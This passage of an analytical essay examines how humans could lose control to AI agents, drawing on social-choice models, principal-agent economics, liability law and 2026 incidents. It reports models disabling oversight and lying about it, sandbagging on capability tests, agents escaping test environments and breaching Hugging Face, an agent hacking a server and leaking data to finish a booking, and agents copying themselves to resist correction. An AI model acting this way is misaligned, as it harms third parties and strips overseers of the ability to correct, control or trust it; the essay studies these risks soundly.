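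There is some laboratory evidence for the first two conditions. When researchers told models to achieve a goal "at all costs", some disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and later made false statements about it. Other models scored lower than usual on ability tests when told that high scores would lead to restrictions on their use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* nevertheless concluded that current systems lacked the capabilities for loss of control, partly because they failed on long tasks. The report came out in February, before AI agents broke out of test environments that summer, so its assessment of current systems may be out of date.

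Passive loss of control can happen even if the system has no tendency to resist. The agent in the ten-year story never refused an order, and the owner gave it each new task for a good reason. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that something similar could happen to whole societies. As AI replaces human labour and thinking, it could weaken the ways people influence the economy, culture and the state, including voting and consumer choice. This could happen without an abrupt takeover or a very large improvement in AI at any one time.

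### Counting the people a decision needs

The extent of such a process is hard to judge when nobody has refused an order. Moon and Boudreaux (2026), in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, propose measuring it with social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups make decisions. A coalition is decisive if it gets its way whenever its members agree, whatever everyone else wants. A decisive coalition is minimal if removing any one member would end that power. They would track how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them.

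Suppose five managers at the freight company choose suppliers by majority vote. Any three of them form a minimal decisive coalition, so there are ten such coalitions, all human. Moon and Boudreaux describe three ways this could change.

In human disenfranchisement, fewer people take part in decisions. If two of five managers leave and the company doesn't replace them, any two of the remaining three can decide.

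Another is AI enfranchisement, in which AI systems join the deciding group. If the company gives the two empty seats to AI agents, there are again ten minimal coalitions of three, but only one is entirely human. If a third agent replaces a third manager, none is entirely human, and the agents can outvote the people whenever they agree with one another. The number and size of the minimal coalitions are the same as at the start, so the change appears only in their membership.

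AI agenda control is harder to spot. Suppose all five managers keep their votes, but an agent first cuts sixty offers to a shortlist of three. Counting the votes would still give ten human coalitions, yet none of them could choose an offer that the agent had left out. To include the agent's control, one would have to measure who is decisive over all sixty offers. The agent would then belong to every decisive coalition, because nobody can choose an offer without its help. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), an interview about the model, Boudreaux calls agenda control the most subtle of the three mechanisms, because people would not know about the excluded options.

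The process has a mathematical end state, in which a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice. That coalition need not contain an AI system. It could be a dictator alone, or the freight owner on the day she founded her company. When a head of government seizes power with the help of AI agents, the end state has the same form whether he rules or the agents do, and only the coalition's members differ.

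Boudreaux gives three reasons why people might be unable to reverse the process. The AI systems would have to agree to hand power back, people might no longer have the skills to use it, and removing systems from so many organisations would be costly and complicated. Only the first reason involves resistance from the AI systems, and the other two already apply to the ten-year-old freight company, where nobody can check a forecast.

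He suggests looking for warning signs in how often people override an AI's recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how many kinds of decision the AI handles. The override rate is the weakest of these signs because it can be near zero either when people have lost control or when they have no reason to object, just as Congress may rarely reprimand an agency for either reason. Slipping in a few bad recommendations to see whether anyone rejects them would be more informative.

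### What people would lose

In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales shows that if AI systems end up with a great deal of power, people will not necessarily have less. Power over someone is the ability to get her to do things she otherwise wouldn't, while power to do things is the capacity to act in a wide range of ways. When one party gains illegitimate power over another, the other loses power by definition. But when a researcher gets rich by discovering a cure for cancer, both she and the patients gain power to do things. The usual argument that AI systems will seek power is that money and technology help with almost any goal, and this argument concerns power to do things.

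Bales distinguishes three ways in which people could lose power:

- domination, where AI systems have illegitimate power over people;
- incapacitation, where people lose the capacity to build good lives for themselves, for instance because they can't get food or shelter;
- disenfranchisement, where people lose their influence over how civilisation develops.

(Moon and Boudreaux use "disenfranchisement" more narrowly, for people dropping out of decisions.)

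People could suffer one of these losses without the others. Bales imagines that humanity keeps most of the Earth's resources and flourishes there, while AI systems build a civilisation across the rest of the galaxy. People would be comfortable and free, but would have a say in almost nothing that happened. The freight owner is in a similar position within her company. She can still live well, since the agent has made her rich, but she no longer has much influence over where the company is going, and her income alone would not show that loss.

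It is less clear whether she is also dominated. Power over someone can be legitimate, as when a good basketball coach directs his players with their consent and for their benefit. On one view that Bales discusses, power over a person is domination unless it is exercised for that person's benefit. On another, it is not domination if the person actually benefits, whatever the purpose. If the agent talks her out of the sale to keep its costs per mile low, and she happens to profit, she is dominated on the first view but not on the second.

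Bales thinks the worst outcomes depend heavily on whether AI systems have broadly scoped goals, which extend over long periods and large scales. A trading system has a narrow goal if it must advise on one trade within the next minute, and a broad one if it must make as much money as possible, by any means and for ever. Only the broad goal gives the system much reason to influence who runs the world. Even then, a system that could use human labour might get it more effectively by trading with people than by forcing them, as countries often do. A more advanced system might not need human labour or be threatened by human interference. In that case it would have no reason to seek power over people, though it could still take the resources they live on. Bales regards the case for radical disempowerment as speculative, and guesses that AI systems won't seek power insatiably.

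Many AI systems with narrow goals could cumulatively disenfranchise people even if none of the systems aims to. Bales mentions this possibility but sets it aside because modelling it would need a separate paper. It is close to what Kulveit and colleagues fear, but it is also the case where it is hardest to say that the AI systems have gained the control people have lost.

### When control passes and when it merely lapses

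Chin and colleagues noted that disruption by AI can make people lose control without any AI system gaining it, just as a driver who faints on a hill loses control of his truck without anyone else gaining it. Stix and colleagues distinguish two things that could set off a loss of control once AI systems have enough access and ability: misalignment, in which a system pursues goals people did not intend, and a pure malfunction. If a software fault makes the freight agent order diesel until the company's account is empty, neither the agent nor any person controls the result. For control to pass to an AI system, the system seems to need goals of its own, the ability to carry them out, and some resistance to correction.

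The first requirement is more complicated than it sounds, because the freight agent's goals came from its owner. *Agency in Humans and AI* (2026) argues that letting an AI system work out its own means to an end reduces human control. A driverless taxi, for example, must be able to swerve without consulting anyone. But the passenger chose the destination, and we would not normally say that choosing a lane gives the taxi its own goals.

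One can test whose goal it is by changing what the other parties want, as well as what the owner wants. If the agent ignores the owner's new wish for speed until its developer changes the training, the developer has more control than she does. The goal belongs to the agent in the relevant sense only if it persists no matter what the owner, the provider and the developer now want.

The system's ability to carry out its goal depends partly on its skill. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists planning, deception and the ability to make copies of itself among the relevant capabilities. But ability also depends on what people give the system, so Stix and colleagues recommend considering where it works, what resources it can reach and what it has permission to do. The freight agent could lease every trailer in the region because it had access to the company's account and no limit on the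 number, whereas even a very skilled agent could not have done so with a $500 budget.

An agent can keep control for longer by resisting correction. If the provider can reset the agent's goal at noon, the agent may decide what happens until then, but the provider can take over from that point. An agent that copied itself to another company's servers at eleven might keep control much longer. People's dependence on an agent can also prolong its control. The freight owner could order the sale of the refrigerated trucks, and the agent would probably carry it out, but she won't give the order because she believes the sale would ruin her.

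Whether the agent controls that decision depends on whether its forecast is true. If the sale would breach the loan agreements, her debt stops her, as it would any owner who had borrowed too much. If the agent made up the breach, it is deciding for her, like the one that talked her out of the fast route. An outside accountant could find out which is the case by reading the two agreements.

### Whether something without aims can hold control

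Many people would object that a computer program can't be in control of anything, because it doesn't want anything. Bales reports a version of this argument based on philosopher John Haugeland's idea that a mind must "give a damn". According to this argument, a system can have goals only if it cares how things turn out, and it can care only if it has a body and a place in a social world. If AI systems can't have these, they can't have goals, and control can't pass to them.

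AI Impacts objects on more practical grounds that people already own software that is far better than they are at particular tasks and makes many "decisions" in doing them, yet they don't generally seem to lose power by owning it. A driver whose satnav picks the route has, if anything, more control over when she arrives.

The usual reply to the first objection is that a system can settle outcomes without an inner life. Chin and colleagues note that a company can want to raise its share price without being conscious, and they likewise judge AI systems by their behavior. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also defines deception and the other capabilities by a system's outputs and their effects, without assuming that the system experiences anything. Bales thinks Haugeland's challenge deserves some weight, but doubts that a system must give a damn to pursue a goal in the relevant sense.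 Future systems might also be built to give a damn.

The reply works if we add that a system controls an outcome only when it steers towards it, finding another way if one is blocked. A coin can settle who kicks off in a football match, but nobody thinks it controls the match, because it doesn't steer towards anything. A thermostat does steer in a small way, but towards a temperature that someone else sets and can change. A capable agent can steer around obstacles that nobody foresaw, and if nobody can change what it is steering towards, it is hard to see what more it would need to be in control. Whether it has experiences may matter a great deal for whether we can blame it or wrong it, but those questions are separate from whether it is in control.

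The practical objection is harder to dismiss, since owners of good software have mostly benefited from it. But a satnav user chooses her destination and can see whether she has arrived. She would be in a weaker position if the same program also recommended the destination and reported whether she had reached it, and if no human driver still knew the roads.

### What principal-agent theory predicts

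For decades, economists have modeled situations in which people depend on better-informed agents. The economist Robin Hanson and the AI researcher Paul Christiano disagreed about what those models imply about the risk that very capable agents will ruin their principals.

They argued about agency rents, meaning what an agent gains from a job beyond the least he would accept for doing it. The gold miner earns such a rent when the mine's owner pays him $100 for a good find. He can expect about $67 in bonuses, but he would do the hard work for $33 or less, because an extra one-in-three chance of $100 was enough to persuade him. He is therefore at least $33 better off than if he had no job and no pay.

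Christiano described a future in which AI systems gain influence at people's expense. Hanson took him to mean that as agents became more capable, they would extract so much rent that people would end up worse off than before. Hanson saw no sign of this in the research on agency, and thought that anyone who expected AI to differ radically from the cases it covers needed to argue for that view.

Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson reviewed the literature in 2020 and asked Christiano whether his scenario required enormous rents. He thought ordinary rents would be enough to give AI systems, over time, more total influence over the future than people had. As an invented example, suppose AI systems hold 1% of the world's wealth, and their wealth grows by 10% a year while people's grows by 3%. After 70 years the systems would hold half of all wealth. People would be about eight times as rich as they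 were, but would have lost a great deal of influence.

It is uncertain whether AI systems could accumulate anything in this way. Carlier and Davidson point out that a system that people switch off after each task can't carry its gains forward. Competition might also keep rents low, since capable AI systems are cheap to copy, though more complex tasks tend to raise them. The freight agent currently owns nothing. Over ten years it has accumulated only decisions, and it could have done this without earning any rent.

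Carlier and Davidson also looked for models in which the principal was less capable than the agent. After a long search and conversations with several specialists, they found only two papers in which the principal's reasoning was more limited. They also found that in most models the principal knows every action the agent could take, even if she can't see which one he takes. Such models can't show whether an agent will think of a disastrous action that never occurred to her, because they include no such action. The models' results also depend on their details, so a finding about one kind of job may not hold for another. Carlier and Davidson concluded that the literature doesn't refute Christiano but provides little evidence about catastrophic accidents.

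Aghion and Tirole's model of real authority allows for a principal who understands only 2% of her choices, but it assumes that the agent's favourite project benefits her on average, so she gains by approving it. Suppose instead that the agent's favourite would harm her as much as her own best choice would benefit her, so that a = −1. With the AI agent from that example (E = 0.02, e = 0.98), she can expect to lose about 0.94B by approving its recommendations. If she knew this, she would refuse them and keep 0.02B. She suffers the larger loss only if she is badly wrong about the agent, a possibility the basic model leaves out.

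Hanson replied that ordinary agency relationships are full of things the principal hasn't thought of, and that economists would have had good reason to model them if existing models had explained real cases badly. This point is fair for employees and contractors but weaker for agents far more capable than their principals, because economists have had few such cases to explain.

Later models include AI but do not quite fill this gap. Athey and colleagues assume that the AI system's aims don't conflict with the principal's. Huang and colleagues assume that the worker knows how good the AI is. Moon and Boudreaux come closer with agenda control, since a group can't tell that an option was left out if it never saw it. Their model can describe what happens when an AI system leaves options out, but only looking at real systems can show how often they do. The freight owner could start by calling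 a few carriers and asking what they had offered her company that week.

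## Whether being liable shows that the principal was in control

The freight company has to pay for the trailers its agent leased overnight, but that alone doesn't show that the owner controlled the leases. Many legal rules make people pay for things they could not have prevented, so a court can hold a firm liable for what its AI agent did without finding that the firm controlled it.

### Paying without having been in control

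Under the doctrine of respondeat superior (Latin for "let the superior answer"), an employer must pay for harm that an employee wrongfully causes in the course of his work, even if she chose him carefully, trained him well and forbade what he did. The victim does not have to prove that the employer could have stopped the employee.

In *Ira S. Bushey & Sons v. United States* (1968), a federal appeals court held the government liable for damage that a drunk Coast Guard sailor caused, although no officer had ordered or known about what he did. The sailor was returning at night to his ship, which was in a floating dry dock, when he turned the wheels that let water into the dock's tanks. The ship slid off its blocks and part of the dock sank. Judge Henry Friendly reasoned that an enterprise cannot fairly disclaim responsibility for accidents characteristic of its activities, and that sailors returning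 drunk are a normal hazard of running a ship.

The right of control still matters under this doctrine. A worker normally counts as an employee only if the firm has the right to direct how he does the job, so a firm usually isn't liable for an independent contractor's carelessness. If a court holds a company liable as an employer, one can infer that the company had a right to direct the worker, but not that it could have prevented the particular act.

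Under strict liability, a person pays even if she took every reasonable care, so being liable can show that she had lost control. In the English case *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), a mill owner hired competent people to build a reservoir. The water broke through some old mine shafts and flooded his neighbour's mine. The mill owner had not known about the shafts, but the judges made him pay because he had gathered something on his land that was likely to do harm if it escaped. In many places, the owner of an escaped tiger likewise pays because she lost control of it.

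Negligence falls between rules that require proof of control and rules that don't. When AI agents break into other companies' systems, the victims' lawsuits would most likely depend on negligence, according to the Cyprus Mail. The victims would have to show that the AI company failed to take precautions against harm it could have foreseen. A firm can lose such a case without having controlled what its agent did, for example because it gave up control that a careful firm would have kept.

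The Business Times' *Who is accountable when an AI agent decides?* describes a case where foresight is hard to judge. A user tells her assistant agent to sign her up for a class at midnight. The server that holds her data is down for maintenance, so the agent hacks it and leaks other people's personal information. According to its reasoning log, it would normally have checked with her first, but it decided that she was asleep and the class might fill up. The cause might be her instruction, a gap in the deploying company's safety rules, or something in the model's training. A court could reasonably blame the company for letting the agent take drastic steps without asking, but that would be a judgment that the company should have controlled the agent.

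### States that fight through armed groups

International courts have had to define control more precisely, because states often fight through outside groups that they pay and arm. A state is responsible for what its own army does, even when soldiers disobey orders. Holding a state responsible for what an outside group does generally requires proof that the state controlled the group, and courts have disagreed about how much control is enough.

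In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), the International Court of Justice, which settles disputes between states, considered whether the United States was responsible for crimes committed by the contras. These were rebels fighting Nicaragua's government, and the United States had financed, trained and equipped them. The court held that even a decisive American role in financing, training and equipping the contras, choosing their targets and planning their operations would not make their crimes American acts. Nicaragua would have had to prove that the United States had "effective control" of the operations in which the contras committed the crimes. The court did hold the United States responsible for its own acts, including arming the contras and laying mines near Nicaraguan ports.

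The judges also considered whether the contras depended so completely on the United States that they were in effect part of its government. They accepted that a state could control a group that depends on it, but asked how much control the United States had actually exercised. This is nearly the opposite of the approach in *Henderson*, the boiler case, where an unused right of control could be enough.

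In *Prosecutor v. Tadić* (1999), the appeals judges at the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia had to determine whether the Bosnian Serb army was acting for Yugoslavia in order to decide whether the war in Bosnia was international. They thought the *Nicaragua* test too strict for organised armed groups and held that "overall control" was enough. A state has overall control if it finances, trains or equips a group and also helps to organise, coordinate or plan its military activity, even if it didn't order any particular operation. For individuals and loosely organised groups, the judges still required specific instructions, or public approval afterwards. They reasoned partly that members of an organised group follow its commanders, so a state that guides the group as a whole doesn't need to instruct each soldier.

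The International Court of Justice returned to the effective control test in *Bosnia v. Serbia* (2007), a case about the massacre of thousands of Bosnian Muslim men and boys at Srebrenica in 1995. The court said that overall control might be a suitable test of whether a war is international, but held that it was too broad for deciding whether a state is responsible for a particular crime. Under the effective control test, the state must have controlled the operation in which the crime took place, and the evidence did not show that Serbia had.

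The court still found that Serbia had failed in its duty to prevent genocide, because it had great influence over the Bosnian Serb forces, knew of the danger and did nothing to avert it. The court awarded no compensation, because Bosnia had not shown that Serbia would have prevented the massacre if it had tried.

These tests apply to states, not to disputes about trailers, but the distinction between them is useful. The freight owner pays for her agent, connects it to the company's account and sets its goals, which resembles overall control. She had nothing like effective control on the night of the leases, because she didn't know the operation was taking place. The reasoning in *Tadić* applies here only if the agent follows general instructions as reliably as soldiers follow their commanders, and it might not in a trailer shortage.

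*Bosnia v. Serbia* suggests another way to judge her. Suppose she had read on Monday that the agent was starting to hoard trailers and did nothing until Thursday. One could then hold her responsible for failing to act on the warning when she could have, without claiming that she made the leases herself.

### The airline and its chatbot

Courts have had few chances to rule on AI agents, and discussions usually start with a small Canadian case about a chatbot. In 2022, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about the airline's discount for bereaved travellers. The chatbot wrongly told him he could book at full price and claim the discount within 90 days, and the airline refused to pay.

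Moffatt took the airline to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the tribunal understood the airline to be suggesting that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity" responsible for its own actions, and called this "a remarkable submission". It held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make sure the chatbot was accurate. It ordered Air Canada to pay.

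The tribunal held Air Canada liable because the airline had put the chatbot on its site and had been careless about its accuracy. It did not need to decide whether anyone at the airline could have foreseen or controlled the particular answer the chatbot gave. The decision does not bind other courts, and a chatbot that misdescribes a fare is very different from an agent that moves money. But the decision shows why it is hard for a company to treat its own software as a separate party.

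### Whose browser was it?

*Amazon v. Perplexity* concerns Comet, a web browser with an optional AI agent called the Assistant, which can shop on Amazon for a user. Perplexity, the AI company that makes Comet, let the Assistant shop there after Amazon had told the company to keep its AI products out of the store. Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and a district court ordered Perplexity to keep the Assistant out while the case continued.

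On August 4, 2026, the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, lifted that order. The act punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a protected computer without authorisation. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, quotes the judges as saying that the Assistant, however advanced, "is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". The user was therefore the person who accessed Amazon's computers, and Amazon was unlikely to win on this claim.

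The technical design determined the result. National Law Review's *When an AI Agent Visits a Website* explains that the Assistant takes screenshots of the user's browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating Amazon's site. Only the browser on the user's computer communicates with Amazon. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), a law firm's analysis, notes that the result might be different if an AI company's servers contacted the website directly.

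So the court decided who accessed Amazon, not who controlled the shopping. If a user asks for a blue raincoat, she decides what the Assistant should look for, and Perplexity's servers determine which pages it visits. If the browser also ran on those servers, she and Perplexity would have the same influence over the choice of raincoat as before, but a court might then find that Perplexity had accessed Amazon.

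Another part of the law comes closer to making liability depend on control. IAPP's *Amazon-Perplexity dispute raises questions over AI agent liability* describes an earlier lawsuit by the airline Ryanair against the travel company Booking Holdings. The court held that someone who "directs, induces, or controls" another's violation of the hacking law may be liable for it. Even under this rule, someone may be liable for inducing a violation they didn't control.

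The Ninth Circuit limited its ruling to access under the hacking laws. It left open whether Perplexity might be liable for the Assistant's actions on other grounds, such as tort (the law of civil wrongs such as negligence). It also said that Amazon could still regulate its users through its terms of service. In September the court rejected another attempt by Amazon to block the Assistant (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

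Amazon then amended its lawsuit. It accused Perplexity of giving the appeals court an account that did not match the evidence from Perplexity's own servers, according to *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026). *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool* (Eslinger, 2026) reported that, at a hearing in November, the trial judge indicated that a claim about the actions of Perplexity's own employees might be viable. By December 1 the judge had cut some of the lawsuit but allowed claims about the Assistant on iPhones and iPads to proceed, according to *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid* (Eslinger, 2026). Perplexity could therefore still lose the case.

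### When autonomy is no excuse

California has dealt with AI autonomy more directly. Under its statute AB 316, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly caused harm may not argue in a civil case that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The governor signed the statute on October 13, 2025, and it took effect at the start of 2026.

Suppose the freight company's agent hires a carrier whose truck has bad brakes, and the truck injures a motorist. If she sues in California, a statute bars the company from defending itself by saying that the agent chose the carrier on its own. The company can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable, that its conduct did not cause the crash, or that others share the blame. The statute does not create strict liability, as a law firm's article on Mondaq points out.

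We can therefore learn little about control from AB 316. Even if the agent did choose the carrier by itself, the statute would bar the company from using that as a defence. Nor would the motorist win merely because the company could not use it. *Mondaq* suggests that defendants will do better by showing how they limited the agent's authority, what controls they had in place and whether anyone else had tampered with the system.

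### What a company knew about its agent

The AI Agent Accountability Act is narrower than AB 316 because it concerns only hacking, but it could also lead to criminal charges. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced the bill on October 1, 2026, after AI companies disclosed several break-ins by their agents over the summer. The bill is still a proposal, and MeriTalk notes that President Trump has repeatedly rejected additional AI regulation.

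*MeriTalk* reports that the bill would apply parts of the hacking act to operators who knowingly run an AI agent that "recklessly causes" damage or loss. Developers would face civil and criminal liability if they knew, or had reason to know, that an agent was capable of hacking and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place. The attorney general and state attorneys general could also sue to stop such conduct.

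It matters whether the user or the agent has to be reckless. A person is usually reckless when she knows of a serious risk and takes it anyway, but it's unclear what this would mean for software. In MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*, Hawley says the plan would make users liable when they deploy agents "in a reckless way", which refers to the user's recklessness. On that reading, a prosecutor would have to show what the user knew when she started the agent, but not that she could direct it afterwards.

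The standard for developers likewise depends on knowledge and safeguards. A developer could breach it by releasing a capable hacking agent without precautions, even if the developer had no influence over what the agent later attacked. A developer that took every reasonable precaution might escape liability even if its agent did the same damage.

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act requires intent, and according to law firms cited in the *Cyprus Mail*, no court has worked out how to establish it when an AI program rather than a person causes the intrusion. Hawley also backs an earlier bill, the AI LEAD Act, which would classify AI systems as products (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*). Someone harmed by an AI system could then bring a product liability claim, as they could over a faulty ladder.

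Hawley objects to AI companies being able to call their products out of control and also avoid responsibility for the harm. He does not claim that the companies control their agents. His position is coherent, which it would not be if liability implied control.

### Theories of who should answer for an agent

In *Employed Algorithms* (2023), the law professor Mihailis Diamantis argues that companies can reduce their liability by replacing workers with software, because the rules on employers' liability were written for human workers. He proposes treating an algorithm as a company's employee if the company has substantial control over it and benefits substantially from it. The company would then be liable for the algorithm's wrongs as it is for a human employee's.

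The freight company would probably meet this test, because it sets the agent's goals, can switch the agent off and keeps the savings the agent makes. If a court used the test, a finding of liability would be good evidence that the company controlled the system, but not that it controlled the choice between ten trailers and all of them. The government was likewise liable for what the drunken sailor did, although it did not control him.

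If liability required control, companies could also have a reason to avoid control. If the owner could escape liability by giving up her power to instruct the agent, she might do so just before a risky season. Courts could prevent this by counting the control she could easily have kept, but they would then be judging what she ought to have done as well as what she could do.

In a white paper summarised by *Mondaq*, Daniel Gervais and John Nay distinguish three matters that people often confuse in arguments about AI. Status is whether something is a legal person with rights, attribution is how courts assign intent and responsibility, and governance is the practical arrangements for liability, regulation and insurance. Courts already attribute intentions to companies, which have no minds, so Gervais and Nay think courts can attribute an AI system's conduct to its developer, deployer or user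 without making the system a legal person.

They propose five factors for deciding when a court should treat an AI system's conduct as intentional:

- how far the system went beyond what a person had told it to do;
- whether it kept pursuing a goal when it met obstacles;
- whether its design encouraged people to rely on it;
- how hard its behavior is to explain;
- whether it worked in a risky setting or with vulnerable people.

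No court has adopted these features as a test. A principal usually has less control over a system that goes far beyond its instructions or behaves in ways nobody can explain. If such features count in favour of finding intent, and a court then attributes that intent to the company, the company could be more exposed to liability when it had less control over the outcome. This is defensible if the aim is to protect other people, but it makes attribution an even worse guide to who was in control.

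Harvard Magazine's *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* describes a proposal by Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain, of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, to sort AI systems by how dangerous they are and whether someone can be held accountable for them. They based it on medieval English law on animals.

| | Someone is accountable | Nobody is clearly accountable |
|---|---|---|
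| Low risk | Pomeranian: a city's chatbot that advises small businesses | Fox: an open-source model that thousands of developers have copied and changed |
| High risk | Pit bull: a system that ranks emergency patients by urgency | Wolf: agents that earn money and create more agents without oversight |

Owners would pay for the harm their Pomeranians and pit bulls cause, and pit bulls would need closer regulation. People would mostly tolerate foxes. The three recommend rules that keep wolves away from anything dangerous, and Weinstock suggests digital "dog tags" that state an agent's owner, permissions and capabilities. He also suggests liability like that of a corporation for agents that nobody can trace to a person, perhaps with insurance pools or government funds to pay victims.

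In this scheme, "domestication" means how responsive a system is to the person or company using it, which is close to the third view of control. But a system can have an accountable owner without being responsive, just as a dog's tag can help victims find out who owes them compensation without making the dog obey its owner. *Harvard Magazine* treats the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents as a version of the wolf case, although everyone knew which company had made the agents.

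### Whether anyone is to blame

A court can make the freight company pay without finding that anyone did wrong. Moral blame seems harder to assign without control, and some philosophers think AI creates cases where nobody deserves it.

In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias starts from the common view that a person is responsible for what a machine does only if she has enough control over it, meaning that she knows how it will behave and can freely decide how to use it. Machines that learn while in use change their own behavior, so neither the maker nor the operator can fully predict it. Matthias concludes that society must either give up such machines or accept a "responsibility gap", in which nobody can fairly be held responsible for some of their actions.

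Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). Suppose an autonomous aircraft deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. It seems unfair to blame its programmers if they warned the army that it could make such choices. It also seems unfair to blame the commander, who sent it to war but did not pick that target. Punishing the machine would be pointless because it can't suffer. Sparrow thinks a war can be just only if someone can be held responsible for deaths in it, so he concludes that using such weapons would be wrong.

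One reply is that people can be responsible for taking a risk even if they don't control how it turns out. A man who drives home drunk and passes out has no control over the car when it hits someone, but he controlled whether to drive. The freight owner could deserve blame for giving an untested agent unlimited access to her company's account. But this reply explains her responsibility only if the risk was unreasonable. If she tested the agent and set sensible limits, and a freak failure happened anyway, it's not clear what she did wrong.

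Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller, in *Just War and Robots' Killings* (2016), accept that there may be nobody to blame in such a case, but don't think this is unique to machines. Engineers build a bridge to withstand a flood of a certain size. If a far larger flood destroys it, people may die without anyone having done wrong, provided the engineers met a reasonable standard. For Simpson and Müller, the important question is how reliable an autonomous machine must be before anyone may use it. That seems right, although such a standard is harder to set for an agent that can do thousands of different things than for a bridge.

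Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens suggested in *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare* (2015) that a person of high enough rank could agree in advance to answer for whatever a machine does. If the freight owner signed such an agreement, the victims would have someone to pursue and she might be more careful, but signing would not give her any more power over the agent.

John Danaher questions whether every responsibility gap needs closing. In *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022), he argues that some choices are tragic because every option wrongs somebody, and that it may sometimes be good to let a machine relieve people of the blame for them. Even if he is right, his argument does not apply to a trailer lease, which does not involve that kind of choice.

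Most people in this debate assume that blame requires some kind of control. If they are right, deserved blame would be much better evidence of control than being liable to pay, but people don't always blame the right person.

### Blaming the person nearest the machine

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that a human operator who had little control over an automated system's failure can still get the blame for it. She calls the person who gets this undeserved blame a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In her account, blaming the operator protects the system's reputation and its makers.

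One of Elish's examples is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in 1979. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape, while a light in the control room suggested that the valve had closed. The light showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. The operators acted on this misleading information, made the accident worse and got much of the blame.

The freight company might treat its dispatcher this way. Suppose he has to check 400 orders in an eight-hour shift, which leaves him 72 seconds for each. He approves a disastrous lease because the agent's summary makes it look normal. His name is on the order, so the owner sacks him. He had the formal authority to refuse, but not the time or information to use it well. The fault lies mainly with whoever decided that one person should check 400 orders.

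Users could end up in a similar position. If the user accesses the website, as the Ninth Circuit held about Comet, the website's owner may take action against her instead of the company that built the agent. In comments published with McCarthy's article, the law professor Eric Goldman asks what the ruling means for Perplexity's users, whom Amazon might sue on several grounds. According to IAPP, Amazon at first suspended customers' accounts, then reversed course. A customer who asked for a raincoat may not know that the agent conceals its identity, and can't change how Perplexity built it.

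### Liability as a reason to regain control

There can be good reasons to hold a company liable even if liability doesn't prove that it was in control. The victim needs compensation, and the company profited from using the agent. Expecting to pay may also make the company more careful. Hawley told a Senate hearing that if AI companies knew they would be liable, they might "pay a little bit more attention" to developing and training their models.

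A company that must pay for its agent's accidents whether or not it was at fault still has a reason to test the agent, because testing should make accidents less likely. *The Business Times* objects that it has no such reason, since a careful company and a careless one pay the same. But they pay the same only once an accident has happened. Suppose testing costs $20,000 a year and cuts the yearly chance of a $1 million accident from 5% to 1%. The company's expected bill for accidents falls from $50,000 to $10,000 a year, so after paying for the testing it is $20,000 a year better off on average.

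The objection is stronger when the company can't pay. If it has only $300,000 and would go bankrupt, testing reduces its expected loss from $15,000 to $3,000. That $12,000 saving is less than the cost of the tests, so the company won't run them. An insurance policy that cost the same for every company would also weaken the incentive to test. Regulators could require companies to carry enough insurance, and insurers could charge more for untested agents.

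A company that has to pay regardless of fault also has a reason to consider whether to use the agent at all. Steven Shavell, an economist, explained in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980) that people who are liable only for carelessness can avoid paying by being careful, so they have no reason to count the harm they cause despite being careful. In this example, that harm is $10,000 a year. If the company must pay for it and the agent saves only $6,000 after all its other costs, the company would be better off going back to a human manager.

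These incentives work best when the party that pays can also reduce the risk. The freight owner can limit what the agent spends, but she can't retrain it. Making her pay for a defect in the model would therefore affect its training only if she could pass the cost on to the provider or switch to another product. A developer can't see how much money she has given the agent access to. This is a reason to divide liability according to what each could do to reduce the risk, whether or not either was in control when the harm happened.

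Holding a company liable can't enable it to do what nobody knows how to do. *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident* (Krishnan, 2026) describes a warning at the same Senate hearing from Chris Painter, the president of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. He said that agents often work too fast and in too great a volume for people to supervise them in detail. Companies therefore rely on AI systems to monitor other AI systems. A company facing a large bill may improve those monitors, but it may also buy insurance, write a contract that shifts the cost to someone else or hire a dispatcher to take the blame. The freight owner's problem has a simpler remedy. After paying for a year's worth of empty trailers, she has good reason to set the spending limit she lacked on the night of the leases.

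## Whether a principal who cannot follow its agents controls what they do

A spending limit protects the freight owner even if she never reads another deal. So she may be able to control an agent she can't follow, as long as something other than her own attention limits or checks it. Two cases from 2026 show how this can fail and how it can work. In July, AI agents at OpenAI broke into another company's systems, and OpenAI did not find out for more than a week. In May, a programmer had agents rewrite over half a million lines of code faster than anyone could have read the result, and the rewrite appears to have gone well.

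### The breach of Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a platform where developers store and share code and data. The agents that broke into it were taking a test called ExploitGym, which measures how well AI models can find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI ran its models without some of its usual safeguards to see the most they could do. It relied on an isolated environment to keep the agents off the internet and away from one another.

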